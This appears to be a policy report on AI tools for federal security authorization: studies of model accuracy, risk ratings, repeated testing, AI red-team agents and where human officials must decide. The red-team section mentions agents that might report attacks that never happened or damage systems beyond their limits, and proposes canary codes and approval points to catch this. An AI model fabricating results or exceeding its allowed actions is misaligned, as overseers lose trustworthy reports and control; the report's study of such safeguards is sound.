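Saha and Shukla (2026), in *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, tested whether models could judge how well an organization's written policies cover 1,007 controls from SP 800-53. Two security researchers read the policies of two real organizations, totaling about 750 pages, and labeled each control as fully, partly or not covered. Eight models then did the same.

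The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the researchers' final labels on 90.7 percent of the controls for one organization (94 errors) and 84.9 percent for the other (152 errors). Assessing every control for one organization took a little over four hours and cost about $85.

The model's accuracy depended heavily on the procedure. Saha and Shukla's method first searches the policies for relevant passages, then has the model decide whether those passages are enough, and finally asks what is missing. When the researchers skipped the search, the same model was right on little more than half of the controls. When they kept the search but combined the two questions into one, it was right on about 70 percent. An agency that buys the model used in a successful pilot could therefore get much worse results if it follows a different procedure.

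Small models are attractive for sensitive systems because an agency can run them on its own computers. *ReCon* (Negi, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested eight that need only an ordinary desktop processor. The researchers had the models check three real sets of policies against the 93 controls of ISO 27002, an international security standard, and compared their verdicts with those of certified auditors. The best model agreed with the auditors on 225 of 279 verdicts, or 81 percent.

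But an accuracy figure should be compared with what a trivial program would score. The auditors had accepted 169 of the 279 items, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with them 61 percent of the time.

| Test | Accuracy | Accuracy from always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, first organization, full method | 90.7% | 47.3% |
| SP 800-53, first organization, no search | 54.6% | 47.3% |
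| SP 800-53, second organization, full method | 84.9% | 43.7% |
| ISO 27002, best small model | 80.6% | 60.6% |
| ISO 27002, Mistral 7B | 65.6% | 60.6% |

Mistral scored 66 percent, only five points more than it would have scored by approving every item. AI Flow's 89 percent on the food management system may also be little better than approving everything, but we can't tell without the distribution of right answers. If 89 percent of the system's items were compliant, a tool that never found a problem would have earned the same score.

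The small models also made a mistake that a reader of their reports could easily miss. The prompt contained both the requirement and extracts from the policy, and many models treated the requirement's words as evidence that the policy met it. One reported that a policy covered data masking, which hides sensitive values from people who don't need them, although the policy never mentioned it. The models' confidence scores didn't help identify wrong answers. In the answers that Negi and colleagues examined, the score mostly matched the verdict, with 30 for a rejection and 90 or 95 for an acceptance. One model gave 65 both when it was right and when it was wrong.

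People don't agree perfectly on these questions either. The two researchers in Saha and Shukla's study worked separately before settling on final labels. Their initial agreement was 0.76 for one organization and 0.71 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mostly about whether coverage was full or partial, for instance when a policy required access reviews but didn't say who should do them. When the stronger models made errors, they also mostly chose a neighboring label. Marking partial coverage as full is the more dangerous mistake because it hides a gap, while the opposite mistake leads to extra review.

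Both studies tested only what the policies say. *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026) tested whether models could judge how far an organization had implemented the requirements of IT-Grundschutz, a German government security standard. The best model was right 32 percent of the time, and the models often underrated the organization, which was highly compliant. They could find the relevant passages but couldn't tell a document that mentions a measure from one that proves the measure is in place. The paper concludes that such models should only propose evidence for a person to judge.

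Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier or are small enough to run on a desktop computer. The strongest current models would probably score higher, but no model can find proof in a document that doesn't contain it.

### Models that rate risk lower than people do

A model can also rate risk instead of giving a verdict on one control. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) wrote 18 answers that a fictional technology company might give to a customer's security questionnaire. The answers were mostly positive, with some weaknesses. Fifty professionals in security and other technology jobs and five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated the risk in each answer from 0 to 10.

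The models rated the risk at 1.94 on average, compared with 3.60 for the professionals. Senior staff and specialists rated it higher, at 3.87. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the professionals' ratings, so the models were much better at ranking the answers than at matching the professionals' level of concern.

Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a fictional company has no true level of risk to compare the estimates with, and the professionals differed widely among themselves. The models' assessments may have reflected the company's assurances as written, while people with experience of such questionnaires discounted them, but the study didn't test that explanation.

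The difference would matter in practice whether the professionals or the models were right. If an agency sent every answer with an average rating above 3 to a person for review, it would send 15 of the 18 answers using the professionals' ratings, but only 3 using the models' ratings. An agency that replaced human ratings with a model's and kept its old threshold would accept more risk without deciding to.

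### The same question on a different night

The studies so far mostly measure whether a model gets an answer right once, but a tool for continuous authorization would judge the same controls repeatedly, often with slightly different evidence. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is for a model to be right every time. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and ran each question six times on 18 recent models.

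The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure was the chance of getting all 16 answers right when a model tried each of the four questions in a group four times. The same models averaged 85.8 percent on this measure. The questions weren't about compliance, and Kelly and colleagues chose ones that at least one model had failed, so the percentages don't carry over to control assessments. The gap between the two measures is still a good reason to test an assessment tool repeatedly.

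If a model were right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes were random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61 percent of the time (0.97 to the 16th power). The actual figure was much higher, so the mistakes were concentrated in certain groups of questions. A model tends to be wrong repeatedly on a few things while being dependable on most.

An agency can catch some of these errors by running the tool several times on the same evidence and sending any control with differing verdicts to a person. This would also reduce noise. If the tool judged 300 of the website's controls every night and 1 percent of the verdicts changed at random, the official would see about three apparent changes each morning when nothing had happened. But repetition can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

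Pictures need particular care. Visual perception errors accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Authorization packages often contain network diagrams, and the Defense Department's 2024 criteria accept screenshots as evidence that a control gate works. Where the underlying data exist, a tool should read them instead of the picture.

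### Linking a weakness to a way in

*From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (Muth and Margraf, 2026) describes a set of agents for plants whose control equipment is too fragile to scan. A language model reads a plain description of the system and lists its components. Ordinary software then looks up known flaws for each component in official databases and ranks them by severity, likelihood of attack and the importance of the machine. The agents connect the worst flaws into attack paths and write a security plan and an assessment report in OSCAL. In a test on a fictional water utility, one mistake occurred in every repetition.

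One path ran from the utility's internet-facing gateway to an old Windows workstation and on to the server that stored the plant's operating history. Scoring each flaw separately could miss this combination. The lookups also kept the model from inventing flaws, so every CVE identifier the agents recorded was real. The agents found 263 of the 292 flaws on a list the researchers had checked by hand.

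But in all five runs the model listed eight components when the utility had seven. The extra one was a generic "Windows" machine. The software correctly looked up flaws for it, and 30 of them reached the final report, making up 8.5 percent of the flaws listed. The report passed the OSCAL format check every time. Each of the 30 findings also cited a real database entry, so following the citations would not have exposed the error, and a reviewer would have had to check whether the machine existed.

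Muth and Margraf suggest that someone who knows the system should check the list of components before the lookups begin. Checking eight lines is far easier than examining about 350 findings afterward. Their method still covers only software flaws, not stolen passwords or dishonest employees.

### Panoptic Junction

Army Cyber Command's Panoptic Junction uses a system's authorization record to direct live monitoring. DefenseScoop's *DOD using Army tool to fulfill directive under AI executive order* describes two sets of AI functions. One set uses threat intelligence and data from eMASS, the Defense Department's database for authorizing systems, to identify which risks matter most for a system's architecture. The other searches the system's event logs for signs of those risks. If the benefits website were an Army system, its eMASS record would list the unsupported file library, and a report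 of criminals attacking that library could lead the tool to monitor the upload server more closely.

The contractor Booz Allen Hamilton built the prototype. During development, the Army adjusted the project to look for "living off the land", in which an intruder uses a system's own legitimate tools and so leaves few obvious traces. One of the two main test scenarios imitated Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that has used this technique inside US critical infrastructure.

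*Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025) reports that the prototype had an 87 percent success rate in detecting malicious activity. Roman was the command's chief of public affairs, and the article does not give the number of attacks in the test or the false alarm rate. It reports that the command was by then running a 12-month production pilot. One aim of the pilot was to reduce false positives, according to DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*.

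Whether the tool is usable could depend on its false alarm rate. Suppose a system produces a million log events a day and 10 of them are malicious. A tool that detects 87 percent of malicious events would find about nine. If it raised a false alarm on just 0.1 percent of the harmless events, staff would receive about 1,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. With the same detection rate but a false alarm rate of 0.001 percent, they would receive only about 10 false alarms a day, and about half of the alerts would be real.

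Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, who led the command, told DefenseScoop that any attacks the prototype missed were "either unsuccessful attacks or behaviors that could be categorized as benign". Both kinds of miss still matter. An official would want to know about a failed attack because the attacker may try again, and an intruder who lives off the land tries to behave in ways that people will categorize as benign. An agency considering the tool would need the pilot's results broken down by type of attack, with the number of false alarms for each system and the time staff spent on them.

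### Continuous attack by AI red teams

With the owner's permission, a red team attacks a system to find out what a real intruder could do. Skilled people are scarce, so most systems rarely face such a test. Carroll proposes that AI agents carry out these attacks continuously and without warning, from a system's development until its retirement. Once a system meets its critical controls, officials would use the red team's findings to decide what to fix instead of treating the remaining NIST controls as a checklist. Programs would have to set aside money for this, either as a fixed share of their budgets or a separate item in their cost estimates.

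For the benefits website, an agent could upload hundreds of malicious files and try to escape from the isolated environment that opens them. The analyst could then use the results to estimate the share of attacks that succeed, instead of guessing. If 200 varied attempts all failed, the success rate for attempts of that kind would probably be below 1.5 percent, since at any higher rate there would be less than a 5 percent chance of 200 straight failures. This assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers would do. If all 200 were variations on one poor method, their failure would be little evidence about how often a better method would succeed.

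A successful attack is much stronger evidence, because staff can repeat it. They could also plant a fake applicant's record containing a random code and count a break-in as proven only if the agent returns the code. This would expose a fluent report of an attack that never happened, but staff would still have to check that the agent hadn't found the code by a shortcut.

An agent's attacks can do damage even when they find a real flaw. For example, corrupting payment records on the live site harms the people the site serves. Testing a copy with invented applicants is safer, but the copy may lack the setting that makes the live site vulnerable. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* calls for points where people can approve or reverse an agent's actions, and for tests of whether the agent stays within its limits when something goes wrong.

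Carroll acknowledges that reviewers may trust the AI too readily or stop thinking for themselves, that its findings may be wrong, and that without guardrails the agents could harm the systems they test. Carroll replies that the present process has similar weaknesses, since assessors without deep technical knowledge already rely on checklists. Compliance staff could retrain to supervise the agents and check their findings, but some experts would still need to know the technology well.

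The comparison with the current process is fair, but Carroll offers no measurements of how AI red teams perform. The plan to drop the rest of the checklist also seems risky. An attack on the website can't show whether staff could restore it after a flood, or whether the agency keeps records long enough to investigate a breach. A red team could replace some of the paperwork about defenses it can attack, but an agency would need another way to check the rest.

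### Agents that carry assessments between agencies

Assessments are stored in separate databases, including FedRAMP's marketplace, the military's eMASS and the intelligence agencies' Xacta. Staff who want to reuse one have to request access and import the data by hand, and they may not learn when the assessment changes. Carroll proposes a "reciprocity agent" that would monitor these databases and pass new findings to each system's own AI red team. If someone discovered a flaw in the cloud service under the benefits website, the agent would send the finding to the website's red team, which would test whether the flaw can be exploited on the site or whether existing protections block it.

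Such an agent would need access to details of weaknesses across the government, which would make it a valuable target for spies. Carroll therefore wants a joint task force from the military, the intelligence agencies and federal AI experts to govern and audit it. Possible safeguards include hiding the names of systems and units, having a person review data before it leaves, and regularly testing whether attacks can trick the agent into leaking data. Carroll would first try the agent on low-impact, unclassified systems, expand its use only if the trial showed that it was accurate and secure, and permanently exclude the systems that command nuclear forces.

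The agent could also spread mistakes. If one agency's assessment wrongly marks a control as satisfied, every agency that receives it may repeat the error, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation. The record should include the original artifact and the name of whoever examined it, so that a second official can see when several favorable assessments rest on the same test.

Carroll's most ambitious proposal depends on these tools working. For defined classes of systems that meet the critical controls, an ATO from any military or intelligence official would let every service use the system, with a few exceptions such as nuclear submarines. Continuous AI red teaming would replace much of the checking that the second and third officials now do. Those repeated reviews waste a lot of time, but they sometimes give another person a chance to notice what the first one missed. If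 the red teams were weaker than Carroll hopes, a flawed system would reach more users after fewer people had checked it.

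## How would a score become a recommendation, and which decisions should stay human?

Suppose a tool estimates that the benefits website's expected loss has risen to $400,000 a year. The official still doesn't know whether to leave the site running, add a safeguard or switch something off. To turn the estimate into a recommendation, the tool needs limits to compare it with, rules for handling missing evidence and a measure of how bad each kind of mistake would be. People have to supply all of these, so they make much of the decision before the tool recommends anything.

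### From a trigger to a recommendation

The process starts with a trigger, such as a scheduled review date, a new software version or a report of a new kind of attack.

The tool then refreshes the evidence. NIST tells agencies to target the controls that a change affects and to reuse earlier results where they can. After a change to the login page, for example, the tool would rescan the web server and rerun the login tests, but it could keep last month's result from the backup drill.

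Next, the tool checks a list of absolute conditions, which good results elsewhere can't offset. The Defense Department, for example, disqualifies cATO applicants for a single finding rated High. For the benefits website, the conditions might be that monitoring is working, that the official who signed the authorization is still in office, and that the site still opens every upload in the isolated environment. If any condition fails, the tool should skip the estimate and recommend a restriction or a full review. Otherwise, many small repairs could offset a switched-off isolated environment in the estimate.

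If every condition holds, the tool estimates how much the risk has changed. It should measure this change from the risk that the official last accepted. Twenty releases that each add $10,000 to the expected yearly loss would each look harmless compared with the previous release, but together they add $200,000.

The tool then compares the result with the official's limits. Suppose the official has accepted an expected loss of up to $500,000 a year. The best estimate of $400,000 is below that limit, but the plausible range might be $250,000 to $700,000, so the tool should report the probability that the risk exceeds the limit and base its recommendation on that probability.

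| Recommendation | When the tool would make it | Example for the benefits website |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | All conditions hold, and the risk is very unlikely to be above the limit | No action until the next scheduled review |
| Continue with conditions | The risk may be above the limit, but a specific safeguard would bring it back | Keep accepting uploads, but only from applicants who have logged in |
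| Restrict | Switching something off would reduce the risk quickly | Stop uploads and accept documents by mail |
| Full review | No available measure is clearly enough, or the change alters what the official accepted | Examine a plan to collect medical records |

A recommendation to continue can wait for the official's next scheduled review, where acknowledging it may take a minute. The other three recommendations are escalations, which the official should see immediately.

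The tool must also be able to abstain, giving no recommendation and reporting why. If evidence is missing, for example because only 40 of the website's 55 servers have reported, the tool can run its estimate twice, once as if the other 15 had passed and once as if they had failed. It should give a recommendation only if both runs lead to the same one, and otherwise abstain and list the 15 servers. It should also abstain when a case is new, for instance when a change matches none of the types the official has agreed the tool may assess.

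The current authorization stays in force while the tool abstains, so a team with bad results might leave a broken scanner unrepaired. The State Department's scoring similarly gave offices a reason to miss scans. To discourage this, the tool could set a deadline, such as five days, after which it would treat missing evidence as a failed condition and recommend a full review.

### Deriving the threshold

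The tool can make two kinds of mistake. In a false clearance, it recommends continued operation although the risk is unacceptable. In a needless escalation, it sends a system whose risk is acceptable to the official for review. Let F be the harm from a false clearance, E the harm from a needless escalation, and p the probability that the risk is unacceptable.

If the tool clears the system, the expected cost is p × F. If it escalates and the official then judges correctly, the only mistake to pay for is a needless escalation, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × E. Escalating is cheaper when

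p × F > (1 − p) × E

Adding p × E to both sides gives p × (E + F) > E, and therefore

p > E / (E + F)

If a false clearance costs 99 and a needless escalation costs 1, the threshold is 1/100, or 1 percent.

| Probability of unacceptable risk | Expected cost of clearing | Expected cost of escalating | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.495 | 0.995 | Clear |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | Equal |
| 5% | 4.95 | 0.95 | Escalate |

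Of the cases just above this threshold, 99 in 100 are acceptable. An official who set this threshold should expect most reviews of these cases to find no problem, and shouldn't take that as a sign that the tool is broken.

F is usually smaller than the full cost of a breach because it covers only the harm expected before someone corrects the mistake. Suppose an unacceptable weakness adds $2.6 million a year to the expected loss, and a needless review costs $1,000. If the next scheduled review would catch the weakness in two weeks, F is about $100,000 and the threshold is about 1 percent. If the next review is a year away, F is $2.6 million and the threshold falls to about 0.04 percent. Frequent reviews therefore reduce the cost of the tool's mistakes, but only if a later review can catch them, so they don't help when the model repeats the same mistake each time.

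The formula also assumes that escalation always exposes the problem. If the official would notice only half of the unacceptable cases, escalation prevents only half of the harm, and the threshold rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent. An agency whose reviews miss this many cases should improve the reviews rather than hold fewer of them.

The reported p also has to match the share of cases that are actually unacceptable. If the tool reports 0.5 percent for a group of cases and 2 percent of them turn out to be unacceptable, it will clear systems that it should have escalated. In Pinto and colleagues' study, some models rated risk lower than professionals did. Those models could cause this mistake if the professionals were right.

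### Who should set the costs

Only the ratio between the two costs affects the threshold, and the ratio depends on the mission. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Cost of a false clearance (F) | Cost of a needless escalation (E) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page of cafeteria menus | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| The benefits website in an ordinary week | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| The benefits website when a review would delay that week's payments | 99 | 11 | 10% |
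| A military system guiding an evacuation | 900 | 100 | 10% |

Far more is at stake with the evacuation system than with the benefits website, but in this example its threshold is ten times as high as the website's in an ordinary week, because delay could also lead to deaths. A rule that sensitive systems always need the lowest threshold would be wrong here.

The authorizing official should work with the people who run the program and the senior official responsible for risk across the agency to decide how much weight to give a false alarm relative to a false clearance. They know how a delay would affect the mission, and they are accountable for the result. A vendor shouldn't choose this weighting as a default setting. Customers complain about too many alerts long before they discover a false clearance, so the vendor has a reason to set the alert threshold high.

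Officials also have biases. An official who fears blame only for a breach may treat E as zero, which makes the threshold zero and sends everything to review. An agency that counts only its own budget will undercount the harm of a breach and send too little to review, because applicants bear most of that harm when someone steals their income records. The agency should write down the values it assigns and its reasons for them, so that a successor or an auditor can challenge them.

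Officials who think nobody can put a price on a late benefit payment can still choose a threshold. Any threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a false clearance and the harm of a needless escalation, even if nobody has written it down. A threshold of 5 percent treats one false clearance as being as bad as 19 needless escalations. Officials can consider whether preventing one false clearance would justify 19 needless reviews, and adjust the threshold from there.

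### A routine patch

Suppose the maker of the website's server software releases a new version that patches a security flaw. The new version is the trigger, though NIST expects agencies to handle most changes through ordinary monitoring.

The team installs the patch on a copy of the site, and the tool scans the copy and reruns the tests. The absolute conditions could be that the maker's digital signature is valid, the patch opens no new connections, the isolated environment still works and the team can restore the old version within minutes. All four hold. The tool estimates that the patch reduces the expected loss and that the probability of unacceptable risk is 0.2 percent, below the 1 percent threshold. It recommends continuing.

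Waiting for approval does unusual harm when the change is a patch, because the flaw stays open in the meantime. CISA's June 2026 directive gives agencies only three days to fix the most urgent flaws. If the delay raises the harm assigned to a needless escalation from 1 to 5, the threshold for escalating rises to almost 5 percent. A tool that used one threshold for every kind of change would therefore hold back too many patches.

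Routine changes can still go badly wrong. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes how the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software in August 2012. A configuration error reactivated old code, which lost the firm $440 million in the 45 minutes before staff stopped it. If the losses built up at a steady rate, stopping it after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million. This supports making quick restoration an absolute condition for the website and watching the site closely after each patch.

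### A new connection to an outside network

Now suppose the agency wants the website to confirm applicants' income by querying a state's wage database. NIST lists changes to a system's ports, protocols or services as possible significant changes, and this one also adds a new source of personal information. The tool should use the change request to identify the possible significant change before anyone opens the connection.

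The tool can test the website's side of the connection, but it has no inventory, scans or test history for the state's network, and the state may have no federal authorization package to share. Suppose the tool estimates the probability of unacceptable risk at 2 to 15 percent, depending on how well the state protects its network. The whole range is above the 1 percent threshold, so the tool can recommend a full review without narrowing the estimate. It can also save the reviewers time by limiting the package to the controls that the connection would affect.

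The official then must weigh what the estimate leaves out. The connection would spare most applicants from uploading proof of income, so fewer files would pass through the unsupported library and payments would arrive sooner. But an intruder in the state's network might gain a path to the website, and the queries would reveal to the state who had applied for benefits. The tool could estimate how many uploads the connection would replace, but the agency's officials, including its senior privacy official, should decide whether faster payments justify telling another government who needs help. According to NIST, Circular A-130 provides a way to resolve the matter if the two officials can't agree on how to protect personal information.

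The official has options besides approving or denying authorization. NIST allows an official to authorize a short period of live testing before every control is fully in place, with restrictions such as a small number of users. For example, the official might approve a 60-day trial with 200 applicants and use the results to narrow the 2 to 15 percent range.

### A threat that changes while the system does not

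On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found, while testing unreleased models, mathematical flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said that the flaws "have always existed" and that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

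The benefits website did not change that day. Every nightly test still passed, so a score computed from those tests would have stayed the same. The weaknesses had already existed in November, but the official now had reason to think the accepted risk was larger than anyone had known. NIST lists new threat or vulnerability information as a trigger for this kind of case.

An automatic trigger might not have fired, because tools usually match a threat to a system by searching the inventory for a named product, flaw or algorithm, and here there was no name to look for. NIST, which sets the civilian cryptography standards, had posted a statement on December 3. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the statement named no algorithms, gave no technical details and was not linked from NIST's home page. A person who followed the news would probably have had to start the review.

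A language model could also have drawn different conclusions from the announcements about how urgent the threat was. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) advised the owners of national security systems to accelerate their move to post-quantum cryptography. It described the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, as a "significant threat". On the same day, NSA and two other federal offices said jointly that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Both descriptions can be true, since a threat can be serious over several years without being immediate. But a tool that found only one of the documents might recommend a shutdown or no action, depending on which one it found.

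Once someone has started the review, the tool can help with NSA's first step, which is to inventory a system's cryptographic dependencies. For the website, these would include its web connections, its stored records and the signatures on its software updates. The tool could mark everything that already uses post-quantum algorithms as unaffected by these findings and everything else as unknown. Matishak and Martin also report that NSA tells operators in its guidance to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods. The guidance is mainly for classified and military networks, but the official responsible for a civilian website could adopt that check as an absolute condition.

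The tool can't responsibly estimate the change in risk. The change is zero if the website doesn't use the weak algorithms, but if it does and attackers learn the method, they might be able to read every application. No evidence would support a probability between those extremes. There are also few earlier cases to learn from. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026), a cryptography researcher called such a warning from NSA "quite rare". The tool should give no estimate, attach the inventory and send the case for full review.

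An official might reasonably let the site continue, on condition that the team finishes the inventory within two weeks and sets a date for switching algorithms. Taking the site offline would immediately harm applicants and would not protect data they had already sent. According to NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls the ability to change algorithms the real measure of readiness. A tool can help measure that ability by timing how long the team takes to replace an algorithm on a test copy of the site.

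Many of the agency's other systems probably depend on the same algorithms. An official who reviewed 200 systems one at a time might find the risk of each tolerable, even though one discovery could expose them all at once. The senior official for agency-wide risk should therefore decide the order and budget of the migration. A tool that assesses one system at a time would have no basis for recommending either.

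The outcome would have been different with a named algorithm. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard requires. Neither affected any production system. A tool could have searched the website's inventory for HAWK and the reduced-round AES, found neither and recommended continuing the authorization. A tool that searched only for "AES" would have escalated almost every system in the government.

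### Dividing the work

Software gathered most of the evidence in all three cases, but the patch was the only case in which the tool could complete the recommendation without help. The table divides the work by task.

| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Watch dates, thresholds and recorded changes | Software | The rule is fixed, and a person may forget a date |
| Collect evidence and run tests | Software | It applies the same test every time, and others can repeat it |
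| Check absolute conditions | Software | Officials have already written them as yes-or-no questions |
| List the system's components | Software, with a human check | One invented component can produce dozens of false findings |
| Judge whether documents satisfy a control | Software, with a human check | Models confuse a document that mentions a safeguard with proof that it works |
| Estimate likelihood and loss | Software, with a human check | Many of the inputs are expert guesses |
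| Recognize a new kind of threat or change | Software, with a human check | A tool may force an unfamiliar case into a familiar category |
| Settle disputes over categorization | People | The dispute is often about which harms matter |
| Set risk tolerance and the costs of mistakes | People | No test result can show how much harm is acceptable |
| Make mission trade-offs | People | The relevant facts and values lie partly outside the system |
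| Grant exceptions | People | An exception is needed because the written rule fits the case badly |
| Accept residual risk | The authorizing official | Someone must answer for the decision, and the rules name this official |

Human checks guard against mistakes that current tools make, so better tools could reduce the need for these checks. If a model learned to distinguish proof from a mere mention as well as a good assessor does, an agency could check a smaller sample of its verdicts. But even a perfectly accurate forecast wouldn't settle the decisions reserved for people.

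In a dispute over categorization, the program office might want to rate the benefits website as low impact, which would mean fewer controls, while the privacy official wants moderate. They may agree on how likely a leak is but disagree about how much it would harm people if their neighbors learned they had needed public money. The office might propose splitting the site into parts and rating each one separately. NIST allows this for choosing controls, but it doesn't change the rating of the whole system. A tool can show how the agency rated similar systems and point out inconsistencies. If it settled the dispute by following past ratings, it would repeat any past mistakes in new systems.

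Software could also help an official set the risk tolerance, for example by showing that a proposed limit would have sent 30 of last year's 400 changes to full review and a stricter one would have sent 90. The official would still have to decide which limit is right.

A person must also approve exceptions, because the tool's absolute conditions would no longer be absolute if it could waive them itself. The tool could draft an exception to the rule on unused accounts for the account that produces tax statements each January, including its limits and a review date, but a person must decide that the rule doesn't fit and approve those terms.

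People arguably handle these tasks badly too. Two officials may apply the same tolerance differently, and a tired official may grant exceptions they would refuse when rested. A tool could reduce these inconsistencies by showing officials how comparable cases were decided and prompting them to explain any departure. This is a good use of software, and the official still makes the decision and supplies the reason.

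### Recommendation only

The cautious position is that software should only recommend. It may collect evidence, estimate risk and draft the decision, but the authorization doesn't change until an official acts. This fits the existing rules without reinterpretation, and it is always clear who made the decision. An agency can also introduce such a tool without first proving that the tool can safely act on its own.

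Waiting for an official to decide takes time. A team that releases software every day can't wait for the official's signature on each version, and an attacker may need only minutes. Keeping software from acting isn't always the cautious choice, because the system keeps running unchanged until the official reads the recommendation. If the tool recommends at 2 a.m. on Saturday that the website stop accepting uploads and the official reads the message on Monday, the site will have accepted uploads all weekend.

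### Automatic continuation within approved limits

Others would have the official approve limits in advance and let software continue any operation or release that stays within them. The Department of Defense's cATO criteria come closest to this. A team with a cATO may keep deploying software that meets approved risk tolerances, and automated triggers fire when the system crosses an approved threshold. The team must also describe each guardrail and what happens when something falls outside it.

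The legal argument in favor is that the official has already decided. NIST lets officials attach terms and conditions to an authorization. On this view, software that checks whether a patch meets those terms isn't accepting risk, just as a guard who checks badges isn't deciding who may enter. The argument against is that NIST makes accepting risk the official's own responsibility, which "cannot be delegated to other officials within the organization". It would be strange if an official could delegate that responsibility to a program but not to an experienced deputy, even though the wording doesn't mention software.

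Which argument is right depends on whether the software is releasing a patch or completing a scheduled review. A patch that stays within the signed terms creates no new risk for anyone to accept, so releasing it automatically looks lawful. In a scheduled review under ongoing authorization, however, the official "affirms or withholds agreement" for continued operation, as Dempsey and colleagues put it. If software recorded that agreement every two weeks because the score was low, it would be making the decision in the official's name without anyone having reviewed the system.

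The form of the limits also matters, because it affects whether the official can foresee what they will let through. If the official approves patches that pass a listed set of tests, open no new connections and leave no finding rated High, two people applying those limits would nearly always agree, so the official can foresee the results. If the limit is instead a score below 400 from a model that the vendor updates every month, the official can't foresee what it will allow, and any update could change that. An official who approves such a limit has in effect approved whatever the model computes. At a minimum, automatic releases should pause after each model update until the official approves the new version.

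Even lawful automation may be unwise if a mistake would be severe. Srivastava and Sah divide the expected loss from an automated decision into three factors:

Expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure and level of automation) × average severity

Automation affects the middle factor, because a person who checks a decision may stop a mistake before it does harm. Suppose the tool misses a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 changes, and that 90 percent of those errors cause harm without a human check, compared with 30 percent with one. If the average harm is $2 million, the check saves an average of $1,200 per change and is probably worth an hour of an expert's time. For the page of cafeteria menus, where the harm might be $2,000, it saves $1.20. These invented figures illustrate Srivastava and Sah's result that the best level of automation falls as severity rises.

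Their own numbers deserve less weight. They infer from Knight Capital's single loss that each deployment had about a 98 percent chance of failure, which treats one disaster as the average result. They estimate that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million and better testing to $45 million. Both estimates depend on assumed probabilities, but they are a useful reminder that more human approval isn't the only way to make automation safer.

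### Automatic restriction but never automatic approval

Another position is that software may restrict a system on its own, but only a person may approve continued operation or lift a restriction. Software can act quickly enough to stop an attack while the official is asleep, and a restriction usually adds no security risk for the official to accept. The Defense Department's criteria already include automation that "automatically kills bad containers" (containers are the isolated packages in which programs run). A person still decides whether to revoke the cATO itself.

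The weakness of this position is that shutting down a service also harms people. The next table gives invented figures for one day on the benefits website, where an attack would cost $2 million. Switching off uploads prevents 90 percent of attacks and costs $5,000 a day in extra work and delayed claims. Taking the whole site offline prevents all attacks but costs $50,000 a day.

| Action | Expected cost if the chance of an attack is 0.1% | If it is 5% | If it is 30% |
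|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | $2,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Switch off uploads | $5,200 | $15,000 | $65,000 |
| Take the site offline | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Each action costs the least in one column. A rule that always favors restriction would spend $50,000 to avoid an expected loss of $2,000 whenever the tool found weak signs of an attack. Under that rule, attackers who couldn't break into the site could also imitate the signs of an attack and cause the agency's own software to take it down.

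A complete shutdown is hard to justify legally as well, because it has the same effect as a denial of authorization, which NIST also reserves for the official. A narrow restriction that the official has written into the terms is easier to defend. For example, the official could allow software to switch off uploads for up to four hours when a specified test fails, provided that the software alerts a person immediately and the website displays instructions for applicants to submit documents by mail. For a full shutdown, a watch officer like the one in the department's 2025 construct could act almost as fast as software and might know that thousands of payments are due that night.

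A rule of "never automatic approval" can also delay restoring a service after the danger has passed. Suppose a faulty scanner caused the failed test, the team replaces it on Saturday morning, and every test passes again. If only the official may restore uploads, applicants wait until Monday because of a fault in the agency's own equipment. The official could agree in advance that software may restore the service once staff have found the cause and the original tests pass, since the site then returns to a state whose risk the official has already accepted. If nobody knows the cause, the site's risk may differ from what the official accepted, and the agency needs a way to reach the official on a weekend.

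## Does an official who signs a machine's recommendation still make the decision?

Carroll reports that authorizing officials can be responsible for hundreds of systems. An official with 300 systems who spends ten minutes a week on each system's recommendation needs 50 hours a week. Officials also have other duties, so suppose this one can spare five hours a week and the tool escalates 15 of the 300 systems.

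| How the official spends five hours | Systems examined | Minutes for each | Recommendations signed unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every system | 300 | 1 | 0 |
| On the escalated systems only | 15 | 20 | 285 |
| On the escalated systems and 15 others picked at random | 30 | 10 | 270 |

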